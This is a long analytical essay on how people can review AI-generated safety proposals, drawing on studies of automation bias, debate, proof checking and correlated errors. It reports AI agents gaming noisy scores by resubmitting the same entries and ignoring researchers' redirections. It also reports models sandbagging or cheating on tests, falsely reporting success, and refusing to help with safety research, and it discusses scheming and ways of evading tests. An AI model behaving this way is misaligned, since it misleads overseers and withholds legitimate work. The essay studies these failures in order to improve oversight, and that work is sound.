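Reviewers see the machine's score only after the first step because, once they have seen it, they can't tell what they would have thought without it. The restatement comes early because it takes little effort and tests whether the proposal has a mechanism. If a reviewer can't write it, the proposal may be empty or the reviewer may lack the background, so a second person should try before anyone rejects the proposal.

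The full procedure is too slow for every candidate. If the first three steps take twenty minutes per proposal, a reviewer can do them for thirty proposals in ten hours. If half the proposals survive and the remaining steps take two hours per proposal, that adds thirty hours. Two reviewers should do the first three steps separately before comparing notes, because an assumption that only one of them lists is often worth discussing.

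No experiment has tested the six steps together. The first step has the best evidence, mainly from studies of people who saw a machine's advice while making up their minds.

### A worked case: the computing threshold

Suppose a language model has generated this policy:

> Developers must carry out safety tests, and publish the results, for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Other models are exempt.

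An operation is one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in the main stage of training at

6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, so it would just escape the rule.

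The reviewer will probably like the rule at first, because it is short, spares small companies and uses a familiar threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOPs a starting point for regulation when it supported California's frontier AI law, SB 53, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

In plain words, the mechanism is that the most dangerous models take the most computing to train, so a government can identify them by how much computing their training used and leave the rest alone. The list of assumptions might include that developers report honestly, that there is an agreed way to count operations, and that the link between computing and danger is stable. The most important assumption is that no model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is capable enough to need the tests.

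The fourth step is to check that assumption by looking for frontier models trained with less compute. Anthropic published an answer on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. The rule would therefore exempt some of the models it was meant to cover.

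The reviewer finds the mistake by searching for a counterexample, using the list of assumptions to decide where to look. Checking the policy's own sources might not have revealed it, because they could all be real and correctly quoted but out of date. Laboratories usually keep their computing figures secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. Two days before Kaplan's statement, EconoTimes's *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) still associated the leading models with about 10^27 operations. A verdict needs a date because a careful reviewer could have accepted the policy on 3 December.

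The counterexample needs checking too. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said the figure includes the later stages of training, not just the first. A reply to the post notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10^26. Anthropic's statement therefore shows that the threshold misses some frontier models, but not that it misses the most capable ones. Anthropic also had no obvious regulatory motive for making the threshold look too high, since it now favours a lower one, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

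The simplest repair is to lower the number. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations for models from large developers, IT之家 reports. This would catch more models today, but the link between computing and ability keeps changing. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given ability every h years, a model that now takes C operations will take only T after

h × log₂(C / T) years

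With h = 1, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 3.3 years. The lower threshold would then have the same fault as the old one.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that a threshold of 10^25 operations would raise costs for smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage. In October he warned that a draft bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He has a point about start-ups, since computing is getting cheaper and they will eventually be able to afford 10^25 operations. Exempting companies below a minimum revenue would answer much of this objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

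Another fix is to apply the duties to developers instead of single models, so that a company that has trained one model above the threshold must test all its models. This would cover Anthropic's smaller models if its largest one is over 10^26, but not the models of a company that keeps them all just below the threshold.

A reviewer might also think of basing limits on pretraining loss instead of computing. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on it. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A rule based only on loss would treat three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) as equals because their losses were almost the same, although they scored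 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

Anthropic proposes to combine several measures, including a model's final capabilities and its ability to escape monitoring, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories. Tests of capability are closer to what the rule is about, but they come after training, whereas a developer can estimate computing beforehand. It makes sense to keep both:

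> Developers above a set annual revenue must test every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, counting all stages of training. The same duties apply to any other model, whoever trained it, that reaches a set score on a short test of dangerous abilities. An independent body reviews both figures every year.

The reviewer then has to look for a counterexample to the new version. One is easy to find, since a developer could train its model to do badly on the short test. Another is that nobody would give the test to a small company's model in the first place. The record might therefore read:

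> As of 5 December 2026, the original should be rejected, and the repaired version should go out for consultation but not become law yet. It is still unclear who would run the short test and how they would notice a model that underperforms on purpose. This decision should be reconsidered if a trial shows that developers can easily defeat the test, or if small companies' costs are much higher than expected.

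The choice between these versions depends partly on values, because wider coverage burdens more companies that pose no danger. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make as it implements the law. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so other states could copy a poor choice.

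The recorded assumptions are also useful for other proposals. backslashN worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. A team that has listed the assumptions behind all thirty proposals can quickly find any others that need the same correction.

### How AI advice changes people's decisions

The best field evidence on screening with AI comes from MIT Solve, which funds social ventures and received more applications than its staff could handle. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) took 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health equity challenge and had 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners decide which should advance to the next stage. Each participant worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4 on each criterion, or with the recommendation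 and written reasons for it. Participants saw a countdown of two and a half minutes for each entry.

The screeners agreed with GPT-4 much more often when they could see its recommendations:

| | Without AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries that GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries that GPT-4 would reject | 38% | about 60% | 65% |

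They were also 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. The written reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, such as whether the applicants had a prototype. On subjective criteria, such as whether the entry deserved an outside reader's time, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

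GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 entries (42%), while the unaided screeners passed about 69%, based on the table's figures. GPT-4 was stricter partly because it was set to pass an entry only if it was at least 75% confident that the entry met each criterion. Lane and colleagues chose this cut-off, which they describe as somewhat arbitrary, to suit the organisers' aim of removing more than half the entries. Screeners who moved towards GPT-4's verdicts were therefore also adopting the researchers' decision about how strict to be, and they may not have realised it.

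*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same 3,002 decisions, found that both groups with AI made better decisions than people alone. The written reasons increased compliance without further improving quality, and they may have led people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. That would be a serious problem in a search for safety ideas, where a team may have made an effort to generate unconventional candidates.

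In mouse-tracking data, screeners who clicked more on an entry were more likely to overrule GPT-4 when it recommended rejection on objective grounds. They may have disagreed because clicking turned up contrary evidence, or they may have already disagreed and clicked to look for support, though two and a half minutes leaves little time for either.

### Automation bias

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion with too little checking. Most of the careful experiments come from medicine, where researchers know the right answer.

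Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

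| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions came from an imaginary product and were often wrong, so the exact figures may not apply to a real clinic. The study also compared results after correct and wrong suggestions, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping.

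*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice greatly improved their accuracy, but wrong advice pushed it well below what they managed unaided. The review adds that people defer more when a suggestion is hard to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Safety proposals are harder to verify than most diagnoses, so their reviewers are probably at greater risk of accepting wrong advice.

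People can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians, in which the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it. That gap could easily be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians, so those with access to it would apparently have gained from trusting it more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other studies suggest doctors benefit more when they are trained to use the model or when it is part of a shared workflow.

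Following bad advice is an error of commission. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes it from an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them to. A reviewer makes an error of omission when an AI report lists four weaknesses in a proposal and the reviewer never looks for a fifth. Rates of agreement with the AI don't capture these errors, because the AI made no suggestion to accept. Listing the proposal's assumptions before opening the report gives a reviewer some protection against them.

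### When help improves judgement

A simple calculation shows why more agreement can mean better or worse decisions. Suppose that there are only two possible verdicts and the machine is right with probability q. Let r be the chance that the reviewer ends up agreeing with the machine when it is right, and w the chance that they agree when it is wrong. Then

agreement = q × r + (1 − q) × w

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

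In the invented figures below, persuasive reasons make the reviewer agree with the machine more, whether the machine is right or wrong. Objections the reviewer can check increase agreement only when the machine is right.

| | r | w | Agreement, q = 0.8 | Accuracy, q = 0.8 | Agreement, q = 0.6 | Accuracy, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.7 | 0.3 | 62% | 70% | 54% | 70% |
| Persuasive reasons | 0.9 | 0.7 | 86% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
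| Checkable objections | 0.9 | 0.3 | 78% | 86% | 66% | 82% |

Persuasive reasons produce the most agreement in every case. They make the reviewer more accurate when the machine is good, though the machine alone would be slightly more accurate still, and less accurate when the machine is poor. Checkable objections make the reviewer more accurate than either the machine or the unaided person.

This fits the results from MIT Solve, where following GPT-4's recommendations was generally a good idea, but its reasons didn't help people tell the good recommendations from the bad ones. It is less encouraging for safety proposals, because the language models Ho and colleagues tested approved most of the unsound ones.

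A team can estimate w for its own reviewers by taking proposals it knows are flawed, attaching a favourable AI report to each, and mixing them into the shortlist. If reviewers accept 14 of 20 planted proposals, w is about 0.7 and the reports are doing harm. The team has to tell reviewers in advance that it sometimes does this, and remove the planted proposals afterwards.

### Critics and debates

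An AI critic looks for faults in a piece of work instead of recommending a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which such critics helped people find flaws in summaries and code but also invented problems. An invented problem does little harm if the critic has to point to the sentence or line at fault, because the reviewer can check it and dismiss it. Vague objections, such as "may not scale", are worse because a reviewer can't confirm or refute them.

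In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared this with consultancy, where people consult a single AI, on factual claims about COVID-19. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate, and the benefit was largest, at 15.2%, for those with mainstream beliefs. The results suggest that hearing the other side helps people more than hearing one side explained better, which fits what happened at MIT Solve.

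The same study found that language models playing people with particular beliefs judged the debates more accurately than real people with those beliefs (78.5% against 70.1%). This is weak grounds for replacing human judges, because the models' training data may have included the facts about COVID-19, in which case their accuracy has little to do with the debates.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) dealt with this by recording what each judge believed beforehand. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The weaker AI models, as the title indicates, did not correct themselves this way. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with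 a p-value of 1.0 this result is no evidence of a real effect.

People who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, so confidence could help a team decide which proposals need another reader. Debate will probably work less well as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research in which debate did best of four ways of supervising a stronger system, but all four worked less well as the stronger system's advantage grew.

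These experiments used questions with known answers. A trial at CDTI, Spain's public agency for innovation, is closer to judging proposals. After the agency had made its funding decisions for 2025, staff and outside experts reassessed applications to predict their social impact, with AI-generated information to help. The information improved their predictions slightly but consistently, according to Apolitical, a platform for public servants. All the groups found the task very hard.

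For a shortlist of safety proposals, AI help is therefore probably most useful after the third step, when the reviewer has a verdict and a list of assumptions. They can ask one model for the strongest case against the proposal and another for a reply, then follow up the claims on which the two disagree. Asking for both helps even when the reviewer already agrees with one side, since a model asked to argue only that side would just add reasons for their existing verdict.

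### Reading the records of a long run

A reviewer of an experimental method has to judge the work behind it as well as the proposal, and research agents produce a lot of work. In 2026 the alignment team at the AI safety organisation Arcadia Impact examined several runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on a problem, typically for about 16 hours. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions, each with a hypothesis and a result. The agents could see one another's submissions and a table of scores.

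The team copied the agents' conversations at various points and asked each copy what the agent was trying to do and whether it would behave differently without competition. Another model then rated how closely the stated aim and actual behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the questioning showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a rival. Another had stopped using the practice test and was working directly on the score from the hidden test. A third had decided that this score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries, hoping for a lucky result. The researcher had missed all of this, though none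 of it ruined the run.

In another run, the most successful of the three cases, the agents reached the maximum score almost at once. Since they couldn't score any higher, they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a correct and useful result. By then, their descriptions of their work were so full of private shorthand that people struggled to follow them, which made even good work slow to verify.

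In the worst run, the agents had the open-ended task of gathering evidence that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude and writing a blog post arguing this. Language models scored the posts. The agents soon found that identical text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 another, and they began resubmitting the same post. After about 150 submissions, the content had hardly changed. The researchers told them to try new things, altered the scoring and supplied a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. They put their original instruction to maximise the score ahead of later requests to do something useful.

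When the team repeated this task with a different model, the researcher made another mistake by dismissing the whole run as worthless. One agent had restarted with an empty memory, stopped resubmitting and collected data from the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers publish. It lost first place in the table while it did this, then went back to trying to raise its score.

The researchers' impressions were therefore too favourable where the scores looked good and too harsh where they looked bad. The team suspects that people who already have an idea of how a run went ask an AI to search the records for what they expect to find. Three cases can't show how often this happens, and the questioning is imperfect because an agent could lie about its aims. In the blog-post task, giving the agents a conclusion to defend may also have encouraged them to take other liberties.

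A reviewer can guard against these mistakes by reading some submissions before the summary or the scores. Ten chosen at random from the whole run, plus a few from the last hours, would probably have exposed the resubmitted blog posts. They could easily have missed the third agent's duplicates in the first run, which were perhaps 5% of the total. At that rate, a random ten will contain none of them about 60% of the time. A program that flags near-identical entries is a better way to find that kind of gaming, and it leaves the reviewer more time for entries that no program flagged.

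### Where the hours go

A comparison by the UK government shows which parts of a review AI shortens. In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the Cabinet Office, wrote two reviews of the evidence on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Researchers did one by themselves and the other with AI tools, including Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4. PublicTechnology, a news site about government technology, gives the hours:

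| Stage | People only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and synthesis | 55.5 | 34.5 |
| Choosing studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Revision | 18.25 | 27.5 |
| Reported total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

AI saved 23% of the time overall, although the rounded figures for the AI-assisted stages add up to half an hour more than the reported total. The first draft came 36.5 hours sooner, but officials in the two departments that commissioned the work thought it weaker than the human draft. Revising it took 9.25 hours longer, which used up a quarter of that saving. Choosing studies also took longer with AI, because the researchers who had scanned the papers themselves already knew them better.

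There was only one review of each kind, so differences between the researchers could explain some of this. The tools are also very old now, and newer ones would presumably be faster and need fewer corrections. The pattern is still a sensible guide for planning. Choosing studies and revising the draft took nearly half of the hours with AI and about a quarter without it. A team that sets aside time for a shortlist based on how quickly a model can summarise it will leave too little time for choosing studies and revising the draft.

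The two reviews reached similar conclusions on two of their three points but used very different evidence. Of 38 references, 16 appeared only in the human review, 18 only in the AI-assisted one and 4 in both. The Behavioural Insights Team considered the sources in both reviews credible, so checking each reference would not have shown how much was missing.

The overlap between the two reviews gives a rough idea of how much they missed. If two independent searches find a and b studies from the same pool, and c of these are the same, the pool contains about a × b / c. The reviews found 20 and 22 studies, with 4 in common, so the pool would contain about 20 × 22 / 4 = 110 studies, and together they would have covered only about a third. The estimate is crude, because reviewers choose studies deliberately and some are easier to find than others. But a reviewer can use the same method on any proposal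 that depends on published evidence. They do a short search of their own before looking at the machine's references, then count how many studies appear on both lists.

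## Deciding how far to rely on a proposal

Once a proposal has passed review, someone has to decide how far to rely on it. They might only run a week's experiment on a small model, or they might rely on the proposal when releasing a more powerful one.

### Three kinds of trust

People who trust an AI system's advice may believe that the system is safe to run, that a particular proposal is sound, or that a set of proposals justifies a large decision, and each of these beliefs needs its own evidence.

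Knowing that a system is narrow mainly helps in judging whether it is safe to run. An engineer can confirm from the settings that a language model has no tools or network access, but the settings don't show whether its proposals are any good. Narrowness helps a little with judging a proposal, since a package chosen from a fixed list is easier to check than an essay, but it hardly helps with a large decision.

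An untrustworthy system can also produce sound work. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, and a valid proof is valid regardless of the aims of the system that wrote it. Running the code can still be dangerous. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a blog post by a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. The mathematician opened them in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the computer.

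Deliberate sabotage would undermine all three kinds of trust. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested four frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, it found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. But in the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) notes that OpenAI has since caught its model GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research tasks. Finding no sabotage in some models is therefore weak evidence that their successors won't sabotage research.

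Large decisions are the hardest to justify. Even if agents find twenty training methods that each reduce a measured failure, the resulting model may not be safe to release. It may have another failure that nobody measured, or it may behave well in the tests behind all twenty results only because they look like tests.

### Checks in order of strength

A computer-checked proof is the strongest check because persuasive writing and tired reviewers can't affect the result. It works only for claims that someone can state mathematically. For example, the proof of LawZero's theorem about its Predictor covers an inequality, but not the argument that the quantities in it are small.

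A repeated experiment with held-out tests comes next. Repeating it with different random seeds shows how much of the result was luck, and the held-out tests guard against score gaming and selection bias. The result still applies only to conditions like those tested. For example, one method that Anthropic's agents found did well on small models but failed on a production model.

In a limited trial, one company or region uses the proposal for a while. The conditions are realistic, so a trial answers some questions better than a laboratory experiment does. It generally ranks below an experiment because there is often only one trial, other things change while it runs, and the people in it may behave well because they know others are watching.

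A simulation takes much less time than a trial and can cover cases that would be too dangerous to try. It deserves more weight than expert opinion only if somebody has compared its earlier predictions with real outcomes. Without that check, it is an opinion written as a program. This was the case when a language model rewrote news stories to estimate the effect of a law.

Expert opinion comes last because experts often disagree, but it's the only check people can apply to every proposal. The stronger checks also depend on it, because someone has to judge whether a proof proves the right theorem or whether a held-out test resembles real use.

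The claims that matter most for large decisions can usually be tested only with the weaker checks. For example, no existing proof or experiment can settle whether next year's model will try to deceive its developers.

### What a proof checker settles

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Human referees can't keep up with papers produced at that rate, so the release is a good test of how much mechanical checking can help them.

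About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three that had none. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the error, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before it.

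With Lean code in hand, a reader still has to ask what the code proves. Xena gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is at least 3. The Lean version makes this claim about all natural numbers, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean will accept it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

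A statement that is true but isn't the one that needed proving is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Suppose a developer proves that a system never takes any action on a list of forbidden actions. If the list omits the action that would do the damage, the proof is still correct but gives no assurance against that damage. Lean can't detect the omission, because the mathematics doesn't determine which actions belong on the list.

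Some of OpenAI's Lean code also leaves out the paper's main theorem. This is true for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with code. One paper concerns Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, though a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought the main theorem had been checked.

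Comparing the statement with the paper can itself be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions the statement depends on take up around 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a mistaken definition would probably have made the theorem false and unprovable.

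Then someone has to run the checker. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem. The code compiled after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had gone through all these steps by mid-November, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

With mechanical checking, the reviewer therefore has to check the statement being proved rather than the reasoning. This saves an enormous amount of work when it means reading a few thousand lines of definitions instead of millions of lines of proof. It would save much less on a safety proposal whose main difficulty is defining exactly what "safe" means.

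For the papers without Lean code, a human referee has to consider how many problems the model attempted, because more attempts give it more chances to produce a faulty argument that looks convincing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the company published results on about 9% of them.

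### What a second check adds

Most safety proposals can only be checked imperfectly, so it helps to know how reliable two checks are together. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are good, and a check passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A second check then examines the proposals that passed the first.

| | Good proposals left | Bad proposals left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
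| Before any check | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After a second, independent check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| After a second check with the same blind spots | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |

The independent check is as accurate as the first, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. In the bottom row, the second check tends to miss the same flaws as the first and passes half of the bad proposals that the first one passed.

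The odds that a proposal is good start at 10 to 990. Passing an independent check multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, whereas passing the check with shared blind spots multiplies them by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. In either case the file would contain two favourable reports, and someone who read only those reports could not tell which case applied.

When two people check a proposal after reading the same AI summary, the second may catch little that the first missed. An experiment and a reader trying to refute the proposal are more likely to miss different problems.

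A team can also measure this overlap using the flawed proposals it plants to test its reviewers. It compares the percentage of all planted proposals that pass the second check with the percentage that pass it among those that passed the first. If the figures are 5% and 50%, as in the example, the two checks miss many of the same flaws, and a different kind of check would be a better use of time.

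### How sound results can add up to a false assurance

Shared blind spots are also central to the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, published in May 2026. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research to show that the next generation is safe. An agent is **scheming** if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argue that the plan could fail anyway. Their argument has five premises:

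1. Before a laboratory deploys a new agent, it needs an overall estimate of the probability that the agent is scheming. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Producing the estimate involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. The research and the estimate will therefore contain errors that nobody notices, whether people or AI agents do the work.
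4. Such errors are harder to find in AI research than in human research.
5. Later results can't be relied on to correct them, because the laboratory may deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the mistake.

If all five are true, a laboratory could be confident and wrong although nobody has tried to deceive it.

The step from the second premise to the third depends on how agents learn. Suppose reviewers tend to approve experiments that test a model's honesty only in settings the model can recognise as tests. An agent trained on their approval learns to design such experiments. When the same reviewers check its work, they approve it for the same reason. The agent isn't hiding anything, and the reviewers may be working carefully.

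Whole fields of science have shared mistakes like this. Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, although there was no good evidence for it. Physicists gave up the idea because they kept doing experiments, including Michelson and Morley's in 1887, and because Einstein's 1905 theory made the ether unnecessary. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects bad judgement, but argue that alignment can't depend on this, since the decisive test could be a catastrophe.

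They give several reasons for the fourth premise. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. There may be too much AI research to review properly, and some of the arguments may eventually be too hard for anyone to understand. Copies of one model also share their training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

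The evidence for this premise is uneven. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but people caught them doing it, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The premise is plausible, mainly because of how approval is used in training, but it is still a prediction, because nobody has compared how many errors go undetected in safety research by AIs and by humans.

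Bowkis and colleagues also explain how the estimate could be wrong even if every paper behind it is right. For example, ten papers could each offer some evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave.

Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory begins with even odds that its new agent is scheming, and that a safe agent always produces a reassuring result while a scheming one does so half the time. If the ten papers are independent, a scheming agent would produce reassuring results in all of them with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. Ten reassuring papers would therefore reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%.

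Now suppose that all ten papers rely on a theory that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, even a scheming agent produces reassuring results every time. The probability that a scheming agent gets through all ten becomes

0.9 × (1/2)¹⁰ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101

and the probability that the agent is scheming, given ten reassuring papers, is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

This is about 90 times the first figure, even though every paper reported its results correctly. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would leave the probability at 9%, but one equally informative paper that didn't depend on the theory would roughly halve it.

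The withdrawn mathematics papers are a small real example, since one sign error invalidated three results. OpenAI could trace which papers used the faulty construction, but dependence between safety studies is often harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this dependence can also change suddenly, for instance if many studies assumed that agents couldn't interfere with their own training and a new agent learns to do so.

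The laboratory could base the estimate on fewer papers, but if an agent picks them, the laboratory has to trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent write a small number of new studies that capture what a large body of research has found, and scoring them by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have little enough to read that they could check the new studies closely, though these could still contain an assumption shared by all the original research.

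### Judging the process as well as the output

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research directly and evaluating the process that produced it. Reviewers can do both. For example, a reader can judge a string theory textbook by working through its claims, but most people who rely on such a book look instead at the professors who wrote it and how other physicists reviewed it.

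The two kinds of evidence also interact. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob probably couldn't have invented a story that good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same story would be weak evidence. Safety proposals have a milder version of this problem. A thorough plan used to be some evidence that its writer had spent weeks on the problem, but a language model can write an equally detailed plan in a minute.

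Carlsmith thinks this is one reason AI research may need closer checking than human research of the same quality. A laboratory usually has good evidence that its own researchers are trying to get the right answer, but less evidence that an AI system is.

People can gather evidence about how far to rely on a system's proposals by testing how its reliability changes as tasks become harder. For example, if they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a system on level 1 and see how well it does on level 2. Success on level 2 is some evidence that the system will also do well on level 3. Someone searching for safety ideas could ask a model about research questions that people answered after the model's training ended, and compare its proposals with what worked.

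Bowkis and colleagues also recommend completed research as test material, but they doubt that success on easier tasks is enough. If people can't mark level 3, they can't confirm that the pattern continued there. A scheming system could also work honestly at the levels people can mark. Process evidence therefore adds the most when the next task is only slightly harder than ones people have already checked, and when there are independent reasons to think the system isn't scheming.

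Carlsmith also has a more modest aim than safe superintelligence. He wants AI systems that do alignment research about as well as the best human experts, which people should find much easier to evaluate than research far beyond their own ability. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to solve part of the problem, because flattery and cheating also spoil AI research unrelated to safety. But if a company deploys a dangerous model because the case for deployment was flawed, it may not get a second attempt, as it would after a failed training run.

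### Handing over the measurable tasks first

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, and they have historically answered such questions fairly well. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they mostly have to judge ideas by thinking about them, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

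This ordering supports handing over the measurable tasks first. Chen and colleagues defend their own experiments against Bowkis and colleagues by arguing that an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person's judgment, shows whether a method reduces jailbreaks. frmsaul goes further and considers such tasks suitable even for untrusted AI systems, since anyone can check the final number. Handing over these tasks would give researchers more time to work out which threats matter, design new measurements and interpret surprising results.

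The reply is good for individual methods, because an agent's misunderstanding of why its method works does not change the benchmark score. But people chose the benchmark, and when Chen and colleagues experimented with a single benchmark, the resulting methods barely worked on others. Bowkis and colleagues also note that tasks which look well defined contain many small judgements. A researcher who automates attacks on a model, for example, still has to decide which behaviours to look for and what counts as a success. The reply also does not address how to combine results. Even if ten methods each reduce one measured failure, those results together do not measure whether a model is safe.

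Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field differently, into three types:

- Empirical research is the design and running of experiments, once somebody has decided what to aim for.
- Conceptual research is theoretical work on what to aim for and how to measure it.
- Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training.

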